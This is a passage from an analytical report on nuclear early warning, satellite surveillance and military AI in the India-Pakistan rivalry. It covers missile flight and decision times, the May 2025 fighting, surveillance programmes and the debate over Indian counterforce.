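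Chinese researchers most fear a human American president who knows where China's missiles are. In the earlier model, better surveillance reduces *a*, the American loss from striking first, and a pledge that a person will make the decision does not raise it again. The pledge addresses a different danger, that a machine might start a war by itself.

China's wider diplomacy on military AI also leaves out surveillance. At the United Nations in 2021, according to SIPRI (2026), China called for human control of "relevant weapon systems", a term that would not ordinarily include a satellite or the software that analyzes its images. Neither China nor the United States has much reason to extend such controls to surveillance. The American satellites that might find a Chinese launcher can also watch North Korea, and China needs similar satellites to track American ships around Taiwan.

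## India and Pakistan: early warning with a few minutes of flight time

India and Pakistan share a border, and a missile fired from one at the other might fly for only five minutes. An American submarine-launched missile could reach China in about 14. In *Early Warning in South Asia*, the physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated how much time for a decision radars and satellites could provide. They concluded that sensors could at best confirm that an attack was real before it landed. They kept much of the mathematics simple so that people outside the two militaries could make their own estimates.

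### Eight minutes from Sargodha to New Delhi

Mian and colleagues calculated how long a missile would coast on a minimum-energy path, then added one minute for the engine burn and one for re-entry. They paired air bases that might host missiles with large cities and possible command posts.

| Launch point | Target | Distance | Coasting time | Total flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargodha, Pakistan | New Delhi | 581 km | 347 seconds | 8 minutes |
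| Agra, India | Lahore | 608 km | 354 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Agra, India | Karachi | 1,128 km | 484 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Sargodha, Pakistan | Mumbai | 1,470 km | 553 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Near Karachi, Pakistan | Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 km | 645 seconds | 13 minutes |

Thiruvananthapuram, near India's southern tip, is on the list because the authors thought it a likely site for India's nuclear command centre. A missile fired from Sargodha at New Delhi travels only about 7 per cent as far as one on a typical flight between the United States and Russia, but it takes more than a quarter as long because missiles fly more slowly over shorter distances.

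An attacker can avoid that slower flight by using a more powerful missile than the distance requires and firing it at a low angle. Mian and colleagues modelled a missile with roughly the range credited to Pakistan's Ghauri. On its longest path, it would climb to 250 kilometres and land 1,082 kilometres away after 556 seconds. On a flattened path, it would climb to only 54 kilometres and cover 611 kilometres in 312 seconds, a little over five minutes. The warhead would need a thin extra layer of heat protection and would be slightly heavier and less accurate. Mian and colleagues paid special attention to flattened paths because an attacker might choose them to defeat early warning.

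### When radars and satellites would detect the launch

A ground radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon, and it has to point a few degrees higher still to avoid reflections from the ground. Mian and colleagues considered a radar like the Green Pine, which India had bought from Israel, at Ambala air base, 437 kilometres from Sargodha. A missile rising straight up from Sargodha would stay hidden until it reached an altitude of 38 kilometres. The radar would detect a missile heading for New Delhi at a slightly lower altitude, about 87 seconds after launch, because that missile would also be approaching the radar.

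Operators would then need about 20 seconds to track the missile and work out where it was going, since both countries carry out missile tests. By then almost 110 seconds would have passed, leaving about 200 seconds before impact if the missile flew on a flattened trajectory. Operators would also have to rule out false radar signals, which birds, rain and even patches of clear air can produce.

Early-warning satellites would help India and Pakistan less than they help the United States and Russia. An infrared satellite can reliably detect a missile's exhaust only after the missile has climbed above the clouds, half a minute to a minute after launch. It would detect the missile 30 to 60 seconds before the radar at Ambala, whereas American and Soviet satellites gained several minutes over radar. Neither India nor Pakistan had such a satellite in 2003. A satellite could still provide an independent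 check on the radar, but Mian and colleagues warned that a second system adds complexity, can fail together with the first, and may make leaders trust a warning more than they should.

### How long leaders in New Delhi would have

The table below subtracts each step from the flight time between Sargodha and New Delhi. The flight, detection and tracking times come from the study, although its detection time is for the flattened path and the table uses it for both paths. The other two figures are illustrative and favor the defender: one minute for officers to judge whether the warning is real, and two minutes to send an order and launch a missile.

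| | Normal path | Flattened path |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 480 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Detection by radar | 87 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Tracking | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Assessment | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Sending the order and launching | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Decision time | 193 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Decision time if tracking and assessment were instant | 273 seconds | 105 seconds |

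Actual procedures have been slower. Mian and colleagues, drawing on research by Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, report that the United States allowed three minutes for assessment, two for sending orders and three for launching a missile. The total of eight minutes is as long as a missile's normal flight from Sargodha. In 1980 American officers took eight minutes to dismiss one false alarm, exceeding the three-minute limit for assessment.

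Mian and colleagues say there would be "no time at all for consultations or deliberation". That is fair for a missile on a flattened path, but less certain for one on a normal path. Russian procedures give the president and defence minister three minutes to decide. An Indian prime minister would have about the same time, the 193 seconds in the first column, but only if every earlier step went perfectly.

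AI could add at most 80 seconds in this example, as the last row of the table shows, and it is unlikely to add that much. In the study's model, the engine burns for 95 seconds, so the missile is still accelerating when the radar first detects it. Its landing point is not yet fixed, so no software can calculate it with confidence. Software also cannot shorten the 87 seconds that the missile takes to rise into the radar's view.

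AI might do more good by rejecting false alarms. From 1977 to 1984, American warning systems produced an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year, about 130 of which needed further analysis. If an Indian system produced a tenth as many of these serious alarms, or 13 a year, and software correctly dismissed nine out of ten, one or two a year would still reach officers who had a minute to judge them. During a crisis, the officers might find it hard to believe that such an alarm was false.

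Outsiders do not know how much AI either country uses for missile warning. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* found that India has released little official information about its nuclear command, control and communications. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) assume that AI in nuclear command worldwide is used mainly for support tasks, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators.

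### Cruise missiles and drones

Cruise missiles fly like aircraft, and many fly low. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives flight times of two to five minutes for India's BrahMos, which flies at about three times the speed of sound, and 10 to 15 minutes for Pakistan's slower cruise missiles. The longer flight does not necessarily give more warning, because a radar on a 10-metre mast can detect a missile at an altitude of 50 metres only when it comes within about 40 kilometres. A missile travelling at 0.8 times the speed of sound covers that distance in two and a half minutes, so its target might get less warning than from a ballistic missile on a five-minute flight. A BrahMos flying equally low would cover the same distance in about 40 seconds.

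A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would take 13 minutes to cover the same 40 kilometres, but a small one can look like a bird on radar. Software that separates small, slow objects from background clutter could therefore add more warning time against drones than against ballistic missiles. Radar aircraft could do the same, but only if they are already flying when the attack begins. A radar at an altitude of nine kilometres has a horizon about 400 kilometres away.

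Air defence units can respond to these weapons without consulting a prime minister. According to ORF's *Air Defence Mechanisms* (2025), India's Israeli-made SPYDER system can engage targets flying as low as 20 metres and fire within five seconds of confirming one. Deciding on nuclear retaliation is harder because radar cannot show what a missile is carrying. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues believe that all of Pakistan's nuclear launchers can also fire conventional weapons (*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*). A government that launched nuclear weapons on warning of a cruise missile could be responding to a conventional attack.

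### Indian and Pakistani warning systems

India has wanted early warning since it began to plan a nuclear force. In 1999 an official advisory board published a draft nuclear doctrine that called for "space based and other assets" to provide it, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *US-Russian Lessons for South Asia*. The draft also called for forces that could move from peacetime deployment to full readiness "in the shortest possible time". In 2002 India confirmed its purchase of the Green Pine radar. According to *Indian Defenses Against Chinese And Pakistani Nukes* (2012), from the military news site StrategyPage, India then developed a similar radar, Swordfish, with Israeli help and had it working by about 2010. StrategyPage's account is hard to check.

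These radars also guide missile defences, which can use a few minutes' warning better than political leaders can. According to Scientific American, India's defence research agency says its planned shield will destroy a missile three minutes after radar detects it. In the example above, that would be 267 seconds into a 312-second flight, leaving 45 seconds to spare. Mian told the magazine that India was unlikely to "reliably intercept anything". The Indian newspaper The Tribune has since reported a successful interception during the fighting of May 2025 (*Delhi-bound Fatah-II missile shot down over Sirsa*), but shooting down one missile is much easier than stopping a large attack.

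India's current plan, Mission Sudarshan Chakra, is more ambitious. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it on 15 August 2025 as a national shield due by 2035. Chinoy and Minhas (2026), who edited the book *Mission Sudarshan Chakra* for a defence institute in New Delhi, describe the plan as an effort to join radars, space-based surveillance, missile defences and cyber capabilities into one system with both offensive and defensive abilities. The book does not state government policy. They justify the plan by pointing to China as well as Pakistan, both nuclear-armed neighbours.

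Less is public about Pakistan's warning radars. In March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan by accident, and Pakistan's air force says it detected the missile soon after launch, Kadidal and Gairola report for the defence publisher Janes. Pakistan had no infrared warning satellite in 2003, though Mian and colleagues took a minister's remark about a satellite for "strategic" needs as a hint that it might want one.

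Pakistan's clearest response to India's missile defences has been a missile designed to get through them. Rajaraman warned that India's plan to protect New Delhi and Mumbai would weaken Pakistan's deterrent and could speed up an arms race. In January 2017 Pakistan first tested the Ababeel, a missile meant to carry several warheads, and said its purpose was to keep Pakistani missiles effective as missile defences grew in the region. The timing and stated purpose both suggest a reaction to India's plans, and it is hard to think of another motive that would explain the design as well. Kristensen and Korda doubt that Pakistan had deployed the Ababeel by January 2026, because it has rarely tested the missile.

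### Warheads in storage and at sea

A country that stores its warheads disassembled cannot launch them on warning. In 2013 Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of Pakistan's missile development complex, said that Pakistan stored each warhead in three or four parts at three or four places and would assemble it only "at the eleventh hour". In 2024 Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, described the country's nuclear capability as "operationally ready" and said that Pakistan does not have a no-first-use policy. The two statements need not conflict, because "operationally ready" could mean ready to assemble the weapons quickly. Practice may also have changed in the 11 years between them.

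Neither man was announcing government policy. Pakistan does not publish the size of its arsenal or a regular account of its doctrine. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 170 warheads, but they are less confident in this figure than in their figures for most other countries. From satellite images, they identify possibly eight or nine missile garrisons, including four or five along the Indian border. Missiles at the border garrisons can reach Indian forces quickly but are exposed to equally quick Indian strikes.

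India's official 2003 nuclear doctrine promises no first use and lets only civilian leaders decide to retaliate, according to IMPRI's *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*. Outside analysts had long assumed that India stored its warheads separately from its missiles. In September 2024, the Federation of American Scientists said India appeared to be raising its readiness, partly by "pre-mating" some warheads, or attaching them to missiles in advance.

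In SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, Kristensen and Korda estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and may have started to place a few on one submarine during occasional patrols. They infer the change from India's submarine patrols and its use of canisters, sealed tubes that hold a missile ready to fire. ThePrint reports SIPRI's breakdown as about 12 warheads deployed and 178 in storage. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports the same total from the Federation of American Scientists, but this is not independent confirmation, because Kristensen directs the Federation's nuclear project and co-writes SIPRI's chapter.

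India has not confirmed any of this. Its defence ministry did not respond to SIPRI's assessment, according to India's World, an Indian foreign policy magazine. The magazine also cites an unnamed former admiral who said that India's first missile submarine, Arihant, had nuclear-armed missiles in its launch tubes on a patrol. India did not officially announce its third missile submarine either. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) says that Indian media learned from defence sources that the boat had entered service on 3 April. Three submarines are generally the minimum for keeping one at sea all the time.

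CAPSS (2026), an air power institute in New Delhi, replied that any such deployment is operational and does not reflect a political shift, since a submarine with empty missile tubes cannot deter anyone. That explains well why India would load the missiles, but it does not make the change less important, because India would now have some complete nuclear weapons outside storage in peacetime. CISS (2026), a research institute in Islamabad, warned that India's move could give Pakistan an incentive to do the same.

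India may be developing its submarines and canister-launched missiles mainly with China in mind. Kristensen and Korda note that India has put more of its effort into longer-range weapons that seem meant for China, and South Asian Voices (2026) connects India's concerns to China's growing arsenal and China's work on launch on warning. Pakistan still has to plan for the same submarines and missiles.

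### Launch on warning or retaliation after an attack

Mian and colleagues feared that early warning would encourage launch on warning. Leaders would have no time to deliberate, so they could only trigger a plan made in advance. One option is to absorb the attack and then decide what to do, in which case a few minutes' notice adds nothing to the nuclear decision. The other is to fire at once, which requires weapons at high readiness. Mian and colleagues thought a military organisation with a warning system would lean towards the second option because it uses the system.

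Fear that AI-assisted surveillance will expose the arsenal to attack could have the same effect, as Sethi (2026), an Indian specialist on nuclear strategy, also warns. Missiles with several warheads, such as India's recently fielded Agni-V, add to the pressure because one missile can destroy several targets.

Short warning could also lead a government to delegate launch authority, so that officers could retaliate if a strike killed the leadership. Pakistan may be most tempted to do this with the Nasr, a battlefield missile with a range of 70 kilometres built to stop an Indian invasion, because an advancing army could overrun its launchers or cut their communications before an order arrived. However, Pakistan's system is publicly described as centralised. A former official of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, says that the division controls all movements and deployments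 of nuclear forces and carries out the decisions of the National Command Authority. The official's account does not cover what would happen if the Authority's members were dead.

The case against launch on warning is that a plan that leaves 25 seconds for a decision is so likely to fail, or to start a war by mistake, that a government may do better to make sure some weapons survive. It can disperse and hide mobile launchers, put missiles on submarines and retaliate hours later. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of Pakistan's estimated 170 warheads, 17 would remain, enough to destroy much of several Indian cities. India's submarines make it easier for the country to wait. Pakistan has less to rely on at sea, where Kristensen and Korda judge that its nuclear capability is still being developed and tested.

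In *When early warning is no warning*, published in The Hindu, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) concluded that both countries should agree to give up early-warning systems. A reader of the newspaper had objected to an earlier version of the proposal, saying that India would be "taken unawares". The objection has some force, because warning can send leaders to shelter and activate missile defences even if it plays no part in nuclear retaliation. Mian and his colleagues replied that launching interceptors on a false alarm could also be dangerous, since the other side might mistake them for an attack. With India now planning a national shield, the proposal has little chance. A promise not to launch nuclear weapons on warning would remove much of the danger and let both countries keep their radars, though neither could verify that the other was keeping its promise.

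Fear of fallout might restrain both India and Pakistan, as SIPRI has suggested of nuclear-armed neighbours in general. Lahore is about 25 kilometres from the border, so a westerly wind of 25 kilometres an hour would carry fallout from an explosion there to India in about an hour. Ground-level explosions, which an attacker might use against bunkers, produce heavy local fallout. The restraint would be weaker for explosions high above a city or an open garrison, which produce much less. Fear of fallout is also more likely to stop a government calmly considering a first strike than one that believes missiles will land in three minutes.

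For now, India and Pakistan probably can't launch most of their nuclear weapons on warning, because the weapons are kept in storage. The dangerous decisions therefore come earlier, when a government in a crisis must decide whether to assemble its weapons and move them out. Kunal Singh, an analyst cited in India's World, argues that attaching warheads to the missiles on India's submarines during a crisis is difficult and could provoke the other side to strike before the submarines leave port. Pakistan would face a similar problem when moving weapons out of its garrisons. If India detected the trucks leaving, it might have hours or days to decide what the movement meant, far longer than any missile-warning radar could provide.

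## India and Pakistan: the surveillance competition before and after May 2025

India would notice Pakistani missiles leaving their garrisons only if it was watching at the time. Both countries are buying satellites and drones that can watch such movements, and they sped up their purchases after four days of fighting in May 2025. Many of the programmes began before the fighting, and India seems to have started some of them with China in mind.

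### Programmes that began before the fighting

In January 1988 an Indian minister, Natwar Singh, warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated". Mirza and Mujahid (2025), in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, quote the speech to show how far India has moved since. In 2018 a defence ministry task force urged India to become a significant power in military AI and listed nuclear warfare among the areas to develop. The ministry set up a Defence AI Council in February 2019. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, describes it as a high-level body chaired by the defence minister, with a separate project agency to bring AI into the armed forces.

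Pakistan's air force opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in August 2020. According to South Asian Voices, the centre works on automatic threat recognition, data fusion and electronic warfare. The army added a centre for emerging technologies to its cyber command in 2022.

The budgets are hard to compare. Mirza and Mujahid compare a $1.25 billion Indian investment in AI, announced in 2024, with $1.67 million for a Pakistani robotics centre founded in 2018. But the Indian figure covers a national programme that mostly serves companies and researchers, while the Pakistani figure covers a single network of university laboratories. Total defence spending is a better guide to what each country can afford. For 2025–26, India budgeted about $81 billion and Pakistan about $9 billion.

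India's largest surveillance purchase is the third phase of its Space-Based Surveillance programme. The cabinet's security committee approved it in October 2024, at a cost of about 270 billion rupees ($3.2 billion). The space agency, ISRO, will build 21 satellites and three private companies will build 31. ISRO has said the satellites will use AI and direct one another, according to SP's Aviation. For example, a satellite 36,000 kilometres up could detect something unusual and signal one in a low orbit to observe it more closely.

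The number of satellites matters because a mobile launcher can hide between sightings. As an illustration, if 40 of the 52 fly in low orbits and each can photograph a given Pakistani garrison twice a day, evenly spaced passes would be 18 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher to drive about 12 kilometres. Only the radar satellites can see at night or through cloud, so the real gaps would often be longer. India could notice that a garrison had emptied but would still struggle to follow the launchers.

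### What is known about AI in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and Pakistan denied involvement. The fighting lasted from 6 to 10 May, according to *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (Peri, 2025). India attacked nine sites that it said militants used, Pakistan struck back at Indian military bases, and India then hit Pakistani air bases.

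Both sides used drones, missiles and electronic jamming, but there is much less evidence that they used AI. The fullest account is by Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*. Sareen, a professor at an Indian business school, writes that AI in air defence, surveillance, logistics and cyber operations "proved pivotal" for India. Sareen's account of the fighting relies largely on Indian newspapers. Nobody has published figures for how many drones India's defences stopped with the software and how many they would have stopped without it, which readers would need to judge the claim.

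India claimed to have stopped Pakistani drones and missiles with Akashteer, a network that links its air defences. South Asian Voices describes the system as fully autonomous and powered by AI. But a network can merge tracks from many radars and alert the nearest battery without machine learning, and India has not published enough to show how much Akashteer's software decides. South Asian Voices also says that AI targeting helped to strike major cities, but gives no evidence for this. Sareen finds no conclusive evidence that Pakistan made widespread use of AI. Both militaries fought with drones and real-time surveillance, and Indian software plausibly sped up air defence, but no public evidence shows that a program chose a target by itself.

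Sareen's account of the damage should also be treated with caution. It reports no significant damage to Indian aircraft, but India's chief of defence staff acknowledged at the end of May that India had lost some jets. It lists eight Pakistani air bases that India hit, but counts Nur Khan twice, once under its older name, Chaklala. Two of the newspaper articles it cites give different totals for the bases hit, six and 11.

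### Air bases and fears for nuclear forces

Satellite images confirmed damage at several Pakistani bases. The most sensitive was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, because the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, has its headquarters nearby. India used conventional weapons and said it was attacking military targets. A Pakistani officer could not have known from the first explosion whether India was trying to close a runway or to cut the arsenal off from its commanders.

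The aircraft on such bases create a similar problem because outside analysts presume that some of Pakistan's F-16 and Mirage fighters can carry nuclear bombs. An attack on an airfield could therefore reduce Pakistan's nuclear forces even if India only meant to win the air war. This entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces does not depend on AI. Khan argues that leaders who think an enemy is watching or targeting their command system may feel pressed to escalate quickly.

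Pakistan sent one nuclear signal on 10 May, when its military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place or was scheduled. Rumours also spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base. The Indian air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The fighting stopped on 10 May, and there is no public evidence that Pakistan moved warheads.

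The strikes showed that conventional missiles could get through Pakistan's air defences to targets close to its nuclear command. That gives Pakistan a reason to disperse its launchers earlier in the next crisis. The strikes are poor evidence that India could find Pakistan's mobile missiles, because India hit air bases, which do not move and whose locations it has known for decades.

### Satellites, missiles and aircraft since the fighting

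India tried to launch its new satellites sooner. In February 2025, military sources told Deccan Herald (2025) that the first would fly in 2027–28. By July, an official said that India had asked ISRO and the companies for early launches and expected the first satellites in orbit by 2026, according to The Mirror Asia's *India fast-tracks border surveillance satellites* (2025). *India to Launch 52 Military Satellites After Operation Sindoor*, published by India's World, puts the first launch in April 2026 and completion in 2029.

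Rocket failures disrupted this schedule. On 18 May 2025, eight days after the fighting ended, India lost a radar-imaging satellite, EOS-09, when its rocket failed. Another rocket of the same type failed on 12 January 2026. The Wire reports that ISRO then launched nothing until 4 September, so it missed the April date.

The September launch carried EOS-05, India's first imaging satellite to keep pace with the Earth's rotation, which lets it watch the same region continuously. ISRO denied that it was a spy satellite, though its chairman said it would provide "strategic data" (The Pioneer's *Eye in the sky is up* (2026)). A report in The Diplomat said the satellite would let India track Pakistani warships, aircraft and movements of strategic weapons, according to Prokerala's *India's EOS-05 satellite could reshape crisis dynamics in subcontinent* (2026).

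Basic optics makes the claim about strategic weapons doubtful. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is roughly 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter. For green light, a distance of 36,000 kilometres and an illustrative one-metre mirror, this is about 22 metres. A large missile launcher would appear as a single blurred dot, if at all. Seeing one-metre details would require a mirror about 22 metres wide, more than three times the width of the James Webb Space Telescope's. EOS-05 can observe weather, smoke and perhaps large ships, and it might alert satellites in lower orbits, but it could not pick out a launcher on a road.

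Pakistan moved faster with Chinese help. It launched six Earth-observation satellites in 16 months, according to ThePrint's *Pakistan’s spy satellite network watching India has grown faster than ever* (2026). Chinese rockets carried several of them, and Business Today (2026) says the newer ones use AI to help process their data. One of these, PRSC-EO3, went up from China on 25 April 2026. The American tracking firm COMSPOC found that its orbit does not provide global coverage but takes it over Pakistan, northern India and Kashmir more often.

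Quwa, a Pakistani defence publication, gives two probable reasons for this orbit. The May fighting had shown that Pakistan could not get fresh images and act on them quickly enough. Pakistan had also signed an agreement in September 2025 with the Chinese company PIESAT for a constellation of 20 satellites. Relying on China could give Beijing some influence over what Pakistan sees in a crisis.

Both countries are also adding weapons. South Asian Voices reports that Pakistan confirmed in June 2025 that it planned to buy 40 Chinese J-35 stealth fighters, and said China had also offered it the HQ-19 missile-defence system and the KJ-500, an early-warning radar aircraft. India approved a plan in May to develop its own stealth fighter, and in July it moved to buy six radar aircraft for about $1.2 billion. Its air force also wants high-altitude drones that can stay aloft for long periods and do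 some of the work of satellites.

On 14 August Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for its conventional missiles, including the Fatah series, with ranges of 140 to 750 kilometres. India has considered a similar force, modelled on China's, since 2021, but had not set one up when the Hoover Institution (2026) reviewed its progress. A separate command could reduce confusion inside Pakistan about which missiles are nuclear, but it helps Indian analysts less because they have to guess which command owns a launcher they see in a satellite image.

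### The argument that India is preparing to disarm Pakistan

Pakistan had reasons to fear Indian surveillance well before 2025. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the political scientists Clary and Narang argued that India was acquiring the means to destroy Pakistan's long-range nuclear missiles, possibly before Pakistan could fire them.

If Pakistan used the Nasr, its short-range nuclear missile, against invading Indian troops, India's doctrine would call for massive retaliation, which most observers take to mean destroying Pakistani cities. Few believe that an Indian leader would order this, since Pakistan could then destroy Indian cities. A smaller reply would leave Pakistan's long-range missiles intact and let Pakistan decide whether to escalate. Destroying those missiles would seem to solve the problem, and India could still call it massive retaliation. But if Pakistan expected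 such an attack, it would have reason to launch its whole arsenal first, and India would then have reason to strike even earlier.

Clary and Narang support this argument with statements by former officials. B.S. Nagal, a retired general who had commanded India's nuclear forces, wrote in 2019 that a first-use policy required the ability to "detect, identify, track, and destroy the nuclear assets of the adversary". He wanted this to work in real time, day and night, in all weather. Other evidence comes from interviews in which Indian officials and officers said that some nuclear weapons were ready for use within minutes or even seconds.

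The rest of the evidence is equipment. In 2003 India's best imaging satellite could distinguish objects about 5.8 metres across, which made it almost useless for finding vehicles. By 2018 its best could distinguish objects 0.65 metres across. India had also acquired its first two radar satellites, and the range of its drones had grown from 300 to 1,000 kilometres, enough to reach and circle over almost any part of Pakistan. A single drone with the right radar could watch a suspected storage site and follow each launcher that left it. Clary and Narang acknowledge that nearly all this equipment has other uses.

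Clary and Narang also doubt that an Indian first strike on Pakistan's strategic missiles would succeed. If it destroyed 90 per cent of them, perhaps five would remain, and India would have to shoot down all five. If its defences had a 70 per cent chance of stopping each missile, the chance of stopping all five would be 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 59 per cent. India's defence research agency has claimed 99.8 per cent, which would raise the overall chance to 99 per cent, but Clary and Narang do not believe the figure. They fear that Pakistan has to respond to the possibility of a successful strike anyway, by building more weapons and deploying them in riskier ways.

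### Replies about numbers, no first use and China

The most detailed reply is *India and Counterforce* (2020) by Rajagopalan, a professor at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. Rajagopalan argues that the clearest sign of a disarming strategy would be a much larger missile force, and that India has not built one. To calculate the force required, Rajagopalan counts all of Pakistan's medium-range missiles and half of its short-range ones as targets, assigns two Indian missiles to each, and holds back 20 for China.

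| Source of the missile counts | Pakistani targets | Indian missiles needed | Indian missiles in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) | 77 | 174 | 60 |
| Military Balance (2020) | 45 | 110 | 54 |

India's position has improved since then. It now has slightly more warheads than Pakistan, and its Agni-V missile can carry several warheads. India is still far from a two-to-one advantage, even if it reserves none for China.

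The calculation treats every Pakistani missile as a separate target, but that is true only after the launchers disperse. In peacetime they sit in perhaps eight or nine known garrisons, and India could aim two warheads at each with at most 18. It would still have to find the stored warheads and any launchers outside the garrisons. The strike therefore looks most feasible in peacetime, when India has the least reason to attempt it. In a crisis serious enough to tempt an Indian leader, Pakistan would probably have dispersed its launchers already, and India would need far more missiles than it has.

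Rajagopalan also defends India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Clary and Narang emphasize remarks by Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, who said that India's doctrine was more flexible than people thought. Rajagopalan points out that Menon has repeatedly defended no first use and has said that three official reviews since 2003 upheld it. Officials restated the pledge at least 20 times in a decade, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi did so in November 2018. If anything, a retired general's recommendation of a new policy is evidence that the old one remains in force. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, had made a similar point in an early reply to Narang, noting that India's nuclear hawks were mostly retired officers.

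This is a good answer to the claim that Indian policy has changed, but it does not settle what India would do in a crisis. Clary and Narang worry that Indian leaders might consider a strike on missiles about to launch consistent with the pledge, and repeating the pledge does not rule out that interpretation. In August 2019 Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said that India had kept strictly to no first use, but that what happened in future would depend on the circumstances.

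The argument from China is stronger. If India used most of its missiles on Pakistan, it would have few left to deter China, a larger nuclear power with which it has a disputed border. India also has long-range missiles because of China, and many of its sensors because of terrorism. After gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, India bought a radar satellite from Israel and brought forward its launch to April 2009. Rajagopalan thinks the accuracy of Indian missiles might suggest an interest in counterforce, but attributes that accuracy to weapons scientists seeking prestige, an explanation Narang himself once favoured.

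India probably has no plan for a comprehensive disarming strike and could not carry one out today. But its ability to find Pakistani forces has clearly grown, whatever its reasons for each purchase. Pakistani planners also have to consider what India could do with its satellites in ten years.

### Indian and Pakistani writing on the AI race

Much of the English-language writing about an AI arms race in South Asia comes from Pakistani authors and institutes. Mirza and Mujahid, writing in the journal of the Islamabad Policy Research Institute, say that India leads the race and is "forcing Pakistan to follow suit". Pakistan has a stake in this view, which supports its case for binding limits on autonomous weapons, for restraint by India's foreign suppliers and for its own military spending. Mirza and Mujahid also describe the rivalry as a security dilemma, which by their own definition requires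 that neither side have malicious intentions. That fits awkwardly with their account of India driving the race and Pakistan only responding.

Some of their technical claims go beyond the evidence. They say that swarms of small drones India acquired in 2023 can hit any target, "specifically nuclear delivery vehicles". A drone may well be able to damage a launcher, but India would have to find the launcher first.

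Indian authors have interests of their own. Sareen presents the May fighting as proof that India's home-grown AI gave it an advantage, a conclusion that helps Indian companies and the case for self-reliance. Rajagopalan published with the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, and Indian strategists benefit from showing that their country is restrained. Agreement between Indian and Pakistani writers that Indian AI is powerful is not independent confirmation, since the former have reason to exaggerate how well it works and the latter how dangerous it is, and especially since both rely heavily on the same Indian press reports and official announcements.

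Khan, who formerly helped run the Stimson Center's South Asia programme, argues more narrowly that AI can affect nuclear risk without entering nuclear command if one side believes its forces have become easier to find. This version of the argument is the most defensible because it does not depend on how well the software worked in May 2025.

### The chain from Washington to Islamabad

Analysts often describe the nuclear rivalries of Asia as a chain. As the United States improves its surveillance, missile defences and precision weapons, China builds more missiles to be sure it can retaliate. India then needs better weapons and sensors to deter China, and Pakistan sees them as a threat. Geography makes the last step hard to avoid because, as Clary and Narang note, any Indian missile that can reach China can also hit Pakistan, though not every missile that can hit Pakistan can reach China. India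 has tested its Agni III, which has a range of 3,200 kilometres, on a high path that brought it down about 1,500 kilometres away, far enough to reach almost any target in Pakistan.

The table applies the three tests of an arms-race reaction to each link.

| Link | Timing | Stated reasons | Other motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to China | Fits missile defence and precise weapons, but AI came too late to start the build-up | General references to threats and military AI | Worse relations, Taiwan, a broad modernisation plan |
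| China to India | Fits the satellites and long-range missiles | Officials cite China, Pakistan and dependence on foreign satellites | Terrorism, the Indian Ocean, prestige |
| India to Pakistan | Fits the Ababeel missile and the 2025 satellite agreement | Pakistan tied the Ababeel to missile defences in the region | Chinese supply, rivalry between the armed services |

China's influence is clearer in the size of India's surveillance satellite programme than in the decision to have one. The plan came before the fighting with Pakistan, and Arthur (2024), in *India plans to spend $3 billion on space*, was already comparing India's efforts with China's in March 2024. Herald Goa's *India to launch 52 surveillance satellites by 2029 in defense space push* calls the programme a direct response to China's military activities in space. But the Indian general in Arthur's article gave a different reason,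 saying the military could not go on depending on foreign satellites. India would also want to watch Pakistan even if China had no satellites, though perhaps with fewer than 52.

The clearest Pakistani reaction to India is still the multiple-warhead Ababeel missile. The evidence for a similar reaction in surveillance is mixed. Two of Pakistan's observation satellites date from 2018, and the run of six launches began before May 2025, so the fighting cannot have started the programme. The fighting may have influenced the orbit of PRSC-EO3, which Pakistan could choose late, and the agreement with PIESAT came only four months afterwards. Pakistan's air force opened its AI centre 18 months after India set up its AI council, which is consistent with a reaction to India. But air forces around the world were opening similar centres in those years, and Pakistan's might have done so anyway.

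A chain also leaves out the help that some of these countries give others. China supplies Pakistan with satellites, aircraft and air defences, and the United States cooperates with India on AI and other military technology. China can therefore increase India's fears by supplying Pakistan, without buying anything for its own forces. If the United States bought fewer sensors, that would do little about Kashmir, the main source of the crises between India and Pakistan.

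### Agreements on nuclear sites and missile tests

India and Pakistan have kept several modest agreements through repeated crises. On 31 December 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and other sites that hold nuclear material. Every January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of these sites with their coordinates. The agreement does not protect air bases or missile garrisons, and it does not prohibit surveillance of the listed sites.

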